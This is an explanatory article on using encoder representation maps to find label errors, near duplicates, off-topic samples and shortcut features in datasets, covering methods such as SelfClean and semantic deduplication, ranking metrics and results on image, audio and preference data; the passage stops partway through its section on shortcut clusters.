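# Using representation maps to find mislabeled data and shortcut features

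## What is a representation map, and what can be wrong with a dataset?

Machine-learning models learn from datasets, which are collections of examples such as photographs, recordings or texts. Each example usually has a label, the answer a model should learn to give. People assemble datasets in bulk from web pages, hospital archives or the work of paid annotators, and mistakes get included. A photograph of a dog may be labeled "cat", or the same photograph may appear under two file names. A million examples are too many to check one by one, so anyone who wants a cleaner dataset has to decide where to look first.

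A neural network turns every example into a list of numbers, and examples it treats as similar get similar numbers. A representation map uses these numbers to give each example a position, and many mistakes end up in odd positions. *Representation-Based Data Quality Audits*, a project page on research led from the University of Basel, describes the typical patterns: an unrelated image lies far from all the others, two copies of an image lie almost on top of each other, and a mislabeled image lies among images with a different label.

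### From photographs to positions

Suppose a dataset contains 300 photographs of animals, 100 each of cats, dogs and cows. An encoder is a neural network that turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called its representation or embedding. The list may contain several hundred numbers, which are the photograph's coordinates in a space with that many dimensions.

An auditor can use an encoder already trained on a large public collection. In *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) mostly train a new one on the dataset being audited, without using its labels, so a wrong label cannot move a photograph toward the wrong group. Their audit method, SelfClean, works best with a training procedure called DINO, in which one network (the student) learns to match the output of another (the teacher) when the two receive different views of the same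 image. The encoder thus learns to give two crops of the same cow photograph nearly the same numbers.

SelfClean measures how far apart two photographs are by cosine distance, which compares the directions of their representations and ignores their lengths. For representations a and b, the cosine similarity is (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), and the distance is (1 − similarity) / 2, which falls between 0 and 1. Suppose each representation had only two numbers. A cat at (3, 4) and another at (4, 3) have similarity 24 / 25 = 0.96 and distance 0.02. A cow at (−4, 3) has similarity 0 to the first cat and distance 0.5. Only a photograph in exactly the opposite direction from the first cat, such as one at (−3, −4), would be at distance 1 from it.

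A photograph's nearest neighbours are the photographs at the smallest distances from it. A cluster is a group of photographs closer to one another than to the rest. With a good encoder, the 300 photographs might form one cluster for each species, but they might equally form one for indoor shots and one for meadows, because the encoder was not trained to group photographs by species.

### Three ways of using a map

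In the most exact method, a program computes distances in the full space, without drawing anything, and uses them to give each photograph or pair of photographs a suspicion score. A person then checks the list, starting with the highest scores. A photograph of a cat whose closest neighbours are all labelled "dog" would appear near the top.

A program can also sort the photographs into clusters, and a person then looks at a few from each cluster to see what they share. This can reveal a pattern that isn't apparent from any single photograph, such as the same photographer's watermark on a whole group of cow photographs.

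Methods such as t-SNE reduce the map's several hundred dimensions to two, so that the dataset can be plotted as a scatter of dots. A viewer can take in a lot at a glance, but two dimensions cannot preserve every distance, so some gaps and groupings in the plot may not exist in the full space.

### Four faults

A label error is an example whose recorded label is wrong, such as a dog labeled "cat". Training on it teaches the model a false association, and testing on it counts the correct answer, "dog", as a mistake.

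Near duplicates show the same thing with small changes, such as one cow photographed twice within a second, or a photograph and its mirror image. Within the training data, they give that cow extra weight and reduce variety. Having one copy in the training data and another in the test data is worse, because the model is then tested on something it has already seen. SelfClean removed the suspect images from the test portion of Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs with many duplicates, and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell by 4.1 percentage points. Such a classifier labels a photograph by finding the most similar training photographs, so it can copy the answer from a duplicate. A linear classifier, which doesn't look up similar photographs, lost only 0.6 points.

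An off-topic sample is one included in the dataset by mistake, such as a scanned veterinary bill in a set of animal images. It adds noise to test scores and wastes training effort. An unusual example, such as a hairless cat, may lie just as far from the other cats on the map as the bill does, but it belongs in the dataset. Gröger and colleagues warn against deleting samples just because they are flagged, since their method can also flag rare diseases as faults.

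*CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, measures how common these three faults are in Fitzpatrick17k. For its 16,577 images, 933 medical crowd workers gave 496,377 yes-or-no judgments on whether a picture belonged in a dataset of skin conditions, whether two images were near duplicates, and whether a label was clearly wrong. After the researchers had combined the answers and experts had reviewed a sample, 4% of the images counted as off-topic, 21% as near duplicates and 32% as label errors. The last figure needs some care, because the workers agreed with each other less on labels than on the other two faults. The labels came from captions in online atlases and cover 114 diagnoses, many of them hard to tell apart. SelfClean's automatic mode, with cautious settings, had put label errors in the same collection at 0.6%, so estimates of a dataset's error rate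 depend heavily on who or what checks it.

The fourth fault, the shortcut feature, is a fault of the whole dataset. If nearly all 100 cows stand on grass, a model can score well by detecting grass, even though every photograph is sound and every label is right. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut feature as one that helps on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ. They show this with a toy network that learned to tell stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images that followed the same rule but no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions.

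That example also shows why ordinary testing misses the fault. A test set split off at random from the same photographs also has cows on grass, so a model that relies on grass does well until it is given a picture of a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues describe a more serious case in which a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from familiar hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could then base its prediction on that hospital's pneumonia rate. They argue that collecting more data does not reliably help, because large datasets have systematic biases too.

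### How to score a ranking

An audit method usually ranks examples from most to least suspect. Suppose it ranks ten of the animal photographs, and a person who checks all ten finds wrong labels at places 1, 3 and 6.

| Place | Label wrong? | Wrong labels so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | no | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | yes | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | no | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | no | 2 | 0.40 |
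| 6 | yes | 3 | 0.50 |
| 7 | no | 3 | 0.43 |
| 8 | no | 3 | 0.38 |
| 9 | no | 3 | 0.33 |
| 10 | no | 3 | 0.30 |

Precision among the top k is the share of the first k items that are truly faulty, and the last column gives it for every k. Someone who checked only the first five photographs would find two errors, a precision of 0.40.

Average precision takes the precision at each place where a faulty item turns up and averages those values: (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.72. On a long list, random guessing scores about the share of faulty items. (On a list of ten luck counts for more, and guessing would average 0.45 here.)

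AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Three faulty and seven sound photographs make 21 pairs of one faulty and one sound photograph. The faulty photograph in place 1 ranks above all seven sound ones, the one in place 3 ranks above six, and the one in place 6 ranks above four. The faulty photograph therefore ranks higher in 17 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5.

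AUROC and average precision can respond differently to the same change in ranking. Swapping places 2 and 3, which moves the second error up by one, raises AUROC to 18/21 and average precision from 0.72 to 0.83. Swapping places 5 and 6 instead also raises AUROC to 18/21, but raises average precision only to 0.76. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove the general result for AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates. Correcting a neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order always adds the same amount to AUROC, but adds more to the precision-recall area the nearer the pair is to the top. They conclude that the choice of measure should depend on the intended use, and they reject the common belief that the precision-recall area is automatically the better measure when positives are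 rare. Average precision is the closer match for a reviewer who will read only the top of the list. However, it can favour methods that improve mainly on groups where positives are already common, so in an audit, a detector might score well by finding errors in the class that has the most of them while neglecting the other classes.

When faults are rare, a ranked list can have a high AUROC and still be nearly useless. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing measures for image analysis, gives an example with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. Near duplicates are an extreme case because the candidates are pairs, and the 300 animal photographs form 44,850 of them. If ten of those pairs are true duplicates, an AUROC of 0.985 still leaves, on average, about 670 pairs that aren't duplicates ranked above each true one. SelfClean had the same AUROC in a test where altered copies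 were added to a collection of X-rays, and its average precision was 0.004. The SelfClean paper suggests that the task may have been hard because X-rays look so alike, and that the collection may already have had faults before the copies were added.

Average precision should also be reported with the share of faulty items, because that share determines what guessing would score. On label errors in CleanPatrick, SelfClean's average precision was 0.387, where guessing would score 0.323. On CIFAR-10N, a set of everyday images with crowd workers' labels, it was 0.134, where guessing would score 0.091. Although its average precision was much higher on CleanPatrick, SelfClean's AUROC was slightly lower there, at 0.583 against 0.611, and neither figure is far above the chance level of 0.5.

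### What counts as a wrong label in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is further training that turns a language model that only continues text into one that answers requests. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with answers. Tulu, one of two open collections compared in *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), holds 0.94 million such pairs on mathematics, code, safety and other subjects. Developers exclude the prompt from the loss, so the model learns to produce only the answer (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The answer is therefore the label, as "cat" is for a photograph, and a wrong label is an answer the model should not learn to give because it is false, irrelevant or harmful.

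Such answers can be common. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), an AI judge found a clearly false or invented claim in 11 of 40 sampled training answers, typically a made-up minimum score or a statistic credited to a real organisation. The true rate could be much higher or lower, since the sample was small and there was only one judge, and the answers came from an early and fairly weak model. Djuhera and colleagues had a language model grade the prompts in Tulu and in the other collection, SmolTalk, and it rated more than 80% of them good or excellent. Such ratings don't measure whether the answers are true, because a clear question can still have a confidently false answer. Lambert adds that models can recover from some noise at this stage if more training follows.

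In preference data, each example instead consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where it is far from obvious which is better. A label is wrong if it marks the worse answer as better. Both answers may be wrong, and the label is still correct if the chosen one is less wrong.

Developers often use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. In the standard version, the probability that the chosen answer wins is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is its score minus the rejected answer's score, and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network already scores the better answer 2 points higher, a correct label produces a gradient of size 0.12 that widens the gap, while a reversed label produces one of size 0.88 that narrows it, about seven times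 as large. The gradient from a reversed label grows as the model more strongly favours the better answer.

Estimates of how many pairs are reversed vary widely. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, scored five open preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model agreed with the recorded choice in only 70–80% of pairs. The fifth consisted of programming tasks, where a syntax error or a missing feature makes the worse answer easier to spot. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, and it flagged 1.4% of one dataset and 48% of another. Both studies included UltraFeedback, where Cleanlab marked 6% of the labels as suspect and the reward model 20–30%. Neither figure is a count of confirmed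 errors. Pan and colleagues also score each answer separately, so an answer that won only because its rival was worse can look like a mistake.

Some preference pairs may have no correct order. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from the wording. When they removed the least consistent annotators from their analysis, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people often hold stable preferences when one answer is plainly better. The problem is with contested value judgments, and even a perfectly consistent annotator may take "helpful" to mean "informative" while another takes it to mean "comforting". Preference data also have shortcut features. Lambert lists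 length, formatting and flattery among the cues that sway annotators and that the model can learn.

When there are only three possible labels, a program can check whether a photograph's label matches those of its neighbours on the map. Answers in supervised data aren't chosen from a short list, and two good replies to the same prompt may not share a sentence, so a difference between neighbours is only weak evidence of a mistake. A bad answer still changes the text that the encoder reads, and therefore the example's position. Reversing a preference label changes neither answer, so both stay in the same place on a map of the texts. A program can detect the mistake there only by comparing the recorded choice with those for similar pairs.

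## How do distances between examples reveal wrong labels and duplicates?

One way to find wrong labels is to compare each label with the labels of similar examples. Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, trace this idea to a 1972 paper by Wilson, which used a majority vote among nearest neighbours. The vote works on any list of numbers, including the permissions, ratings and other store data of the 870,514 apps in the 2026 study. For photographs or sounds, it needs an encoder that puts similar examples close together.

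### The neighbour vote

For each photograph, a program finds the k nearest neighbours on the map, counts their labels, and flags the photograph if the most common label differs from its own. With k = 5, it would flag a photograph labeled "cat" that has four neighbours labeled "dog" and one labeled "cat". *SEI-SHIELD* (2026), a method for training systems that recognise individual radio transmitters, replaces the yes-or-no vote with a score, the share of neighbours that have the example's own label. The photograph above would score 0.2.

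*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) defines the assumption behind the vote among neighbours. A dataset has (k, δ) label clusterability if an example and its k nearest neighbours all belong to the same true class with probability at least 1 − δ. When δ is small, the neighbours' labels are like repeated measurements of one true label, so a few wrong ones have little effect on the vote.

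Suppose there are only two possible labels, all the neighbours are truly cats, and each has a 20% chance of having the wrong label, independently of the others. A majority vote of five neighbours is wrong if at least three of their labels are wrong, which happens 5.8% of the time. A vote of eleven is wrong 1.2% of the time. If each label has a 40% chance of being wrong, these figures rise to 32% and 25%.

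Adding neighbours helps only while they are the same kind of thing as the example. If a dataset has eight photographs of hairless cats, the 21 nearest neighbours of any one of them must include at least 14 photographs of something else. If most of those are dogs, the vote will lead the program to flag a correct label. There is no general rule for the best number of neighbours, k. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that the accuracy of the similarity-based detectors it proposes depends on k, the dataset and the model, and that the best setting has to be found by experiment.

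The calculation also assumed that mistakes are independent. An annotator who takes hairless cats for dogs will mislabel a whole neighbourhood, and the vote will then support the wrong label and flag the few photographs that somebody else labeled correctly. Training the encoder without labels, which the *SEI-SHIELD* paper gives as the reason its noise detection is immune to confirmation bias, keeps wrong labels from affecting only the examples' positions, because the neighbours still vote with their recorded labels.

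Vote shares are also hard to compare between examples. Suppose one photograph is labeled "dog" and its neighbours are 60% cats and 40% dogs. Another is labeled "cat" and its neighbours are 34% cats, 33% dogs and 33% cows. The second looks more suspect because a smaller share of its neighbours match its label (0.34 against 0.40), even though its label is the most common one among its neighbours and the first photograph's is not. Zhu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the matching share by the square root of the sum of all the squared shares, which is √(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.72 for the first photograph and 0.58 for the second. The scores become 0.55 and 0.59, so the first photograph is now more suspect. They then rank the examples within each recorded label and flag the lowest-scoring ones, up to the number they estimate to be mislabeled.

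*A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, 2026) describes Relabeler, a more recent system that also goes beyond the local vote by checking each label against the dataset as a whole as well as nearby examples. Examples that pass join a pool of clean data, which the system uses to improve a classifier in each round.

### SelfClean's three scores

SelfClean, the audit method of Gröger and colleagues, scores each image or pair of images from 0 to 1 for each of three faults, without needing a vote. For all three, a low score means the image or pair is suspect.

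To find near duplicates, the program scores every pair of images by cosine distance and sorts the pairs from closest to farthest.

To find off-topic samples, SelfClean starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It measures the distance between two clusters as the distance between their closest members, a rule called single linkage. Suppose a dataset consists of four cat photographs and a scanned veterinary bill. Two of the cats are 0.02 apart and merge first. A third cat joins them at 0.03, a hairless cat at 0.12 and the bill at 0.35. SelfClean then goes through the merges in reverse order and, at each one, adds the smaller cluster to the ranking next. The bill therefore comes first and the hairless cat second, so a reviewer has to decide that the bill is a mistake and the cat isn't. Two scanned bills might merge with each other early, but the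 pair would still join the cats last, and both would be at the top of the ranking.

For label errors, SelfClean uses two distances. One, d_same, is the distance to the nearest image with the same label, and the other, d_other, is the distance to the nearest image with a different label. The score is

d_other² / (d_same² + d_other²).

Suppose a photograph labeled "cat" is 0.30 from the nearest other "cat" and 0.10 from the nearest "dog". Its score is 0.01 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.10, so the label is suspect. If the distances were swapped, the score would be 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 0.90, and the label would look correct. If the distances were equal, the score would be 0.5.

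The score depends on only one neighbour with the same label and one with a different label, so a single mislabeled neighbour can change it a lot. Suppose two photographs of the same cat are 0.02 apart, and one is mislabeled "dog". If the nearest real dog is 0.30 away, the mislabeled copy scores 0.004. If the next nearest cat is 0.10 away from the correctly labeled copy, that copy also gets a low score, 0.04. This does little harm when a person reviews the list, since both copies appear near the top and the contradiction is obvious. Gröger and colleagues found that the clearest label errors were often near duplicates with different labels.

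The problem is worse if both copies have the same wrong label. Each is then the other's nearest "dog", at a distance of 0.02, and if the nearest correctly labeled cat is at 0.10, both score 0.96. Because duplicates can hide a shared error in this way, it makes sense to look for them before checking labels. Using more neighbors also makes the score less dependent on a single image. DataEval, a software library with a related distance ratio, uses 50 by default. Its scale is reversed, so a score of 1.0 or more marks a likely error.

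### How many faults are there?

A ranking doesn't show how many images are faulty, so SelfClean also has an automatic mode that looks for scores too low to belong with the rest. It stretches the scale by replacing each score s with log(s / (1 − s)). Scores of 0.01 and 0.001, which are almost the same on the original scale, become −4.6 and −6.9. For single images, the program then sets aside the lowest 10% of scores, where the faults may be, and fits a smooth curve to the scores from there to about the 22nd percentile. It uses the curve to estimate how low the scores of sound images should go, and counts an image as a fault if a sound image would have less than a 0.5% chance of scoring that low. The limit is much stricter for pairs because there are so many of them.

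The 10% is a guess, but Gröger and colleagues found that changing it hardly affects the count. The count does depend on a second setting, which determines how extreme a score must be to be counted.

With cautious settings, the automatic mode gave these estimates for some widely used datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Images | Off-topic | Near duplicates | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k | skin photographs | 16,574 | 0.1% | 14.8% | 0.6% |
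| ISIC-2019 | magnified skin lesions | 33,569 | 0.0% | 3.6% or 5.4% | 0.3% |
| PatchCamelyon | lymph node tissue | 327,680 | under 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| VinDr-BodyPartXR | X-rays | 16,086 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Food-101N | food from the web | 310,009 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| ImageNet (validation) | everyday objects | 50,000 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The paper gives two inconsistent rates of near duplicates in ISIC-2019, 5.4% in its text and 3.6% (1,200 of 33,569 images) in its table. The researchers left out pairs that a dataset already recorded as showing the same person, patient or lesion, so the duplicates they found in ISIC-2019 and PatchCamelyon are ones that those records had missed. In collections taken from the web, duplicates often came from pages that used the same illustration or from a program that saved both a picture and its thumbnail.

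SelfClean's estimates of duplicates are more believable than its estimates of label errors. For Fitzpatrick17k, its duplicate estimate of 14.8% is not far from the 21% that human raters later found, but the same raters found dozens of times as many label errors as it had estimated. The gap in label errors is similar for ImageNet's validation set, where SelfClean flagged 0.5% of the labels and an earlier study cited by Dobles Montalvan and colleagues found that at least 6% were wrong. Two copies of a picture are nearly always unusually close, so their score stands out. Mislabeling an image as a similar diagnosis may make its score only slightly low, and the automatic mode is designed to ignore such scores.

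### What people found at the top of the rankings

Gröger and colleagues also had people check the rankings. For each combination of four datasets and three kinds of fault, they mixed the 50 items ranked most suspect with 50 random ones and hid the ranks. Medical experts judged the two skin datasets, and paid crowd workers judged ImageNet and Food-101N. In nine of the twelve comparisons, the top 50 contained significantly more faults than the random 50.

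| Dataset | Off-topic: top 50 / random | Near duplicates: top 50 / random | Label errors: top 50 / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDI (skin) | 12% / 8% | 12% / 0% | 22% / 32% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 14% / 4% | 100% / 0% | 54% / 12% |
| ImageNet | 62% / 48% | 92% / 0% | 36% / 0% |
| Food-101N | 24% / 4% | 100% / 0% | 72% / 34% |

Results were best for near duplicates by a wide margin. The 12% for DDI is unsurprising because this carefully checked collection has only 656 images, and the automatic mode had found only four near duplicates there. The experts also agreed almost perfectly on duplicates (0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is full agreement), but only moderately on off-topic samples (0.52) and label errors (0.55).

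The label results are good for three of the datasets and bad for DDI, where the experts found more errors in the random images than in the suspect ones. That difference could easily be due to chance. However, DDI's diagnoses come from pathology reports, and the experts still rejected the labels of about a third of the random images, which suggests that a photograph may not be enough to judge the diagnosis. The off-topic result for ImageNet is also odd. Crowd workers called 48% of random ImageNet pictures irrelevant, so they probably understood the question differently from the researchers.

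Searching for unusual images risks flagging pictures of under-represented people. Gröger and colleagues tested for this by measuring how well the off-topic ranking separated each group from everyone else. For skin types in DDI and Fitzpatrick17k, AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected if the ranking were unrelated to skin type. In CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, women's images tended to rank somewhat earlier than men's (AUROC 0.56 against 0.44).

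To measure how much work a ranking saves, the researchers counted how many items a person must inspect to find a given share of the faults, and divided by the number needed in random order. They averaged this fraction over all shares, using STL-10, a set of 5,000 everyday photographs in which they had planted faults. The average was 1.8% for near duplicates, 20% for off-topic images and 21% for label errors, which they summarise as a 5- to 50-fold saving. The 50-fold figure somewhat overstates the benefit, since nobody would search more than 12 million pairs of photographs in random order. The 5-fold figure better indicates what a reviewer of labels would gain, although natural mistakes can be harder to spot than labels changed at random.

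### The best encoder depends on the fault

All of these scores depend on where the encoder puts the images. Gröger and colleagues compared three encoders on STL-10 after adding X-rays as off-topic samples, adding altered copies as near duplicates, and making some labels wrong. The first encoder was trained on ImageNet's million or so images with their labels, the second on the same images without labels, using DINO, and the third on STL-10 itself, also using DINO. The table gives average precision. Guessing would score about 0.03 on off-topic samples and label errors and almost zero on duplicates.

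| Encoder trained on | Off-topic | Near duplicates | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 0.016 | 0.246 | 0.630 |
| ImageNet, without labels | 0.137 | 0.061 | 0.695 |
| STL-10, without labels | 0.274 | 0.471 | 0.248 |

Training the encoder on STL-10 itself worked best for finding off-topic images and duplicates, even though STL-10 is a tiny fraction of the size of ImageNet. Both ImageNet encoders were far better for finding label errors.

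The encoder trained with ImageNet's labels did worse than guessing at finding off-topic images. In a closely related test, a reviewer following its ranking would have needed nearly five times as many checks as one working in random order. A likely reason is that single linkage merges the most similar images first. An encoder that has learned to tell dogs from aeroplanes may represent all X-rays almost identically, so they merge at once into a dense core. The everyday photographs, which differ more, then join one by one and look like the outliers.

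The researchers suspect that much of the ImageNet encoders' lead on label errors in STL-10 arises because STL-10's pictures come from ImageNet. Their tests on other images support this. On X-rays of different body parts, average precision for label errors was about 0.95 with every encoder they used. On the skin photographs of DDI, an encoder trained on the dataset itself scored 0.35, while the two ImageNet encoders scored 0.37 (pre-trained without labels) and 0.22 (pre-trained with labels). ImageNet pre-training is therefore a good choice for checking labels on pictures that resemble ImageNet's, but there is little reason to expect the same advantage on other images.

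The type of network matters too. The encoders in the table were small vision transformers. When the researchers instead trained ResNet-50, a larger network of another type, on STL-10, average precision rose from 0.25 to 0.69 for label errors but fell from 0.27 to 0.04 for off-topic images.

A further experiment shows that the map depends on how the researchers made the different views of each image that DINO uses in training. Leaving out changes in colour and size raised average precision for duplicates from 0.47 to 0.67, but lowered it to 0.04 for off-topic images and 0.13 for label errors. Leaving out small crops raised it to 0.40 for label errors and made it much worse for the other two. No recipe was best for all three faults, so an auditor who cares mainly about one may want to choose the encoder that detects it best.

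Wrong labels are also harder to find when there are many classes. On about 500 carefully checked skin photographs with planted label errors, SelfClean's AUROC was 0.81 with three broad categories and 0.69 with 104 specific diagnoses. With so many diagnoses, most photographs have few nearby examples of the same one.

### The same scores on sound recordings

Part of the same group applied the method to audio in *Representation-Based Data Quality Audits for Audio* (Gonzalez-Jimenez, Gröger and colleagues, 2025). They split each recording into segments, computed a representation for each segment and averaged these to get a single position for the whole file. They left the three scores unchanged.

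The choice of encoder turned out differently. They first followed the recipe for images and trained an encoder on the dataset being audited, ESC-50, which has 2,000 five-second clips of sounds such as rain, animals and machines. With faults planted in 5% of the clips, this encoder did much worse than BEATs, an existing encoder trained on a large general collection of audio:

| Encoder | Off-topic (AUROC) | Near duplicates (average precision) | Label errors (average precision) |
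|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ESC-50 | 0.222 | 0.400 | 0.586 |
| BEATs | 0.766 | 0.606 | 0.927 |

Training BEATs a little further on the dataset made almost no difference. The researchers attribute the failure of dataset-specific training to the small number of short clips, and recommend using a ready-made encoder unchanged. But STL-10 isn't much larger, so dataset size can't be the whole explanation. The training method also differed. The audio encoder learned by contrasting clips with one another, an approach that had also done worse than DINO on most of the image tests.

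SelfClean had mixed results on real recordings. It found duplicates almost perfectly in GTZAN, a well-known set of 1,000 music tracks with documented faults, with an average precision of 0.977. It scored only 0.182 on GTZAN's label errors, probably because the boundaries between musical genres are subtle. On a private collection of 763 recordings of industrial pumps, it scored 0.750 for label errors but 0.121 for duplicates. A pump repeats the same sound 60 to 70 times a second, so two separate recordings can be as alike as two copies. Many of the clips that SelfClean wrongly ranked as off-topic were unusually short or contained a stray noise, such as a laboratory door closing, and the researchers point out that someone might reasonably call these off-topic.

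On ESC-50 with planted faults, the rankings cut review work by a factor of 34 for duplicates, 18 for label errors and 2.7 for off-topic clips. As with images, duplicates were the easiest to find.

### Copies shared between training and test data

When copies of a photograph end up in both the training and the test data, the leak inflates the test score. Random splitting makes such leaks likely. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of a dataset to training, and a test photograph has a duplicate, there is an 80% chance that the model has trained on the duplicate.

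Gröger and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on 100 random splits of each of five datasets to see how much faults change test results. They first removed the images flagged by the automatic mode from the test data, then from the training data as well. The table shows the median change in F1 score, in percentage points, at each step.

| Dataset | Nearest-neighbour: test data cleaned | Nearest-neighbour: training data cleaned too | Linear: test data cleaned | Linear: training data cleaned too |
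|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDI | +1.2 | 0.0 | +1.0 | −0.7 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | −4.1 | +0.1 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| ImageNet | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Food-101N | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

Cleaning the test data can raise or lower a score, because leaked duplicates inflate it and wrong labels reduce it. The only large change is the drop already mentioned for Fitzpatrick17k, which has by far the most duplicates. Cleaning the training data as well changed the median by less than half a point in nearly every case. Several of these small gains are statistically significant, but a developer would hardly notice them. On this evidence, the audit mainly makes test scores more accurate and improves models only slightly, if at all.

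Dobles Montalvan and colleagues got an even less encouraging result when they removed suspect apps from their training data. They wanted to predict which apps Google would take down for breaking its rules, but their labels record only whether an app was still in the store at a second check. These labels can be wrong because some developers withdraw their own apps and some spam apps have not yet been caught. The researchers flagged suspect apps with a neighbour vote and two other detectors. Removing the flagged apps never improved the model, and it got worse as they removed more.

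The detectors had still found labels that followed the opposite pattern to the rest. When the researchers trained a model on only the 3,021 training apps that all three detectors had flagged, it scored an AUROC of 0.25 on the test apps, far below chance. But the test apps have labels of the same doubtful kind, so a model that had become better at predicting rule-breaking might not score higher on them.

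An alternative to deleting duplicates is to keep all copies on the same side of the train-test split. This suits medical collections, where several pictures of one lesion taken over time can be valuable. Many datasets record which pictures belong together, but the records can be wrong. In PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photographs of skin lesions, SelfClean's ranking matched the recorded lesion numbers poorly, with an average precision of 0.10. Three dermatologists reviewed the first 200 candidate pairs in the ranking and unanimously judged 56 to be near duplicates. Of those 56, 32% had faulty lesion records, so a split based on the records alone could have put one picture of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set.

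The same technique can threaten privacy. Nobody had trained SelfClean to recognise faces, but on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, its average precision for finding two pictures of the same person was 0.31, compared with 0.0002 for guessing. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the technique to identify someone in a supposedly anonymous dataset.

Cleaning test data also carries a risk, because anyone who chooses which test examples to remove can influence the result. As a compromise, Gröger and colleagues suggest training the encoder only on the training data, having a person confirm every fault in the test data, and never changing a test label. They also recommend reporting how many faults were found in each of the training and test sets, and how many duplicates appeared across the two. They admit that some bias remains, because the method still determines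 which candidates a person sees.

### Finding duplicates in web-scale data

Comparing every pair becomes impractical as datasets grow. A dataset of N images has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many images means about a hundred times as many comparisons. PatchCamelyon's 327,680 images form about 54 billion pairs. Gröger and colleagues list this quadratic growth as a limitation of their method.

Semantic de-duplication avoids most pairwise comparisons by clustering the examples first. Abbas and colleagues introduced a well-known version, SemDeDup, in 2023. An existing encoder computes a representation for every example, and the standard k-means algorithm divides the examples into many clusters. The program compares pairs only within each cluster. When a group of examples are closer to one another than a chosen threshold, it keeps one and removes the rest.

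A collection of 400 million images has about 80 quadrillion pairs. If k-means divides the images evenly into 50,000 clusters, each cluster has 8,000 images and about 32 million pairs. Comparing only images in the same cluster takes about 1.6 trillion comparisons in total, fewer by a factor of 50,000, but it misses duplicates in different clusters. A loose threshold for what counts as a duplicate also removes pictures that are merely similar, such as two different cows in the same pose.

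Abbas and colleagues removed half of the data from part of LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images. This roughly halved the training time, with little loss in the trained model's performance. Their aim, unlike SelfClean's, was to avoid spending compute on examples that are almost the same, and a threshold that suits this purpose may be far too loose for deciding whether a test image has leaked into the training set.

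D4, which Tirumala and colleagues published in 2023, builds on this procedure to filter the text used to train language models. It removes semantic duplicates and then clusters the remaining documents again, because large groups of near-identical pages, such as those made from a template, can form their own clusters and distort the first clustering. It then removes the documents closest to the new cluster centres, on the grounds that they are the most typical and add the least. The researchers reported a training efficiency gain of about 20% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

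When a program keeps one picture from each group of similar ones, it also unintentionally determines which people remain in the dataset. Slyman and colleagues (2024) found that de-duplication could worsen social biases in models trained on LAION images. Their method, FairDeDup, changes the rule for choosing which picture to keep. It did better than SemDeDup on two tests of fairness, while the models' general performance stayed about the same.

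## How do clusters reveal shortcut features?

A neighbour vote finds a wrong label because the label differs from those around it, but a shortcut feature can group photographs whose labels agree. If nearly every cow in a dataset stands on grass, the photographs of cows on grass may lie close together on the map. They all have the label "cow", so the vote agrees with each label. To find the shortcut, someone has to check what the photographs in a cluster have in common besides their label.

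Suppose a dataset has 100 cows and 100 dogs, and all 200 labels are correct:

| | On grass | On a beach |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 95 | 5 |
| Dogs | 5 | 95 |

If an encoder groups the photographs by animal, the cows and dogs form separate clusters, and a neighbour vote flags nothing. If it groups them by background, the grass cluster contains 95 cows and 5 dogs, and the beach cluster contains 95 dogs and 5 cows. The vote will then probably flag the 5 dogs on grass and the 5 cows on the beach, because most of their neighbours are the other animal, even though their labels are right.

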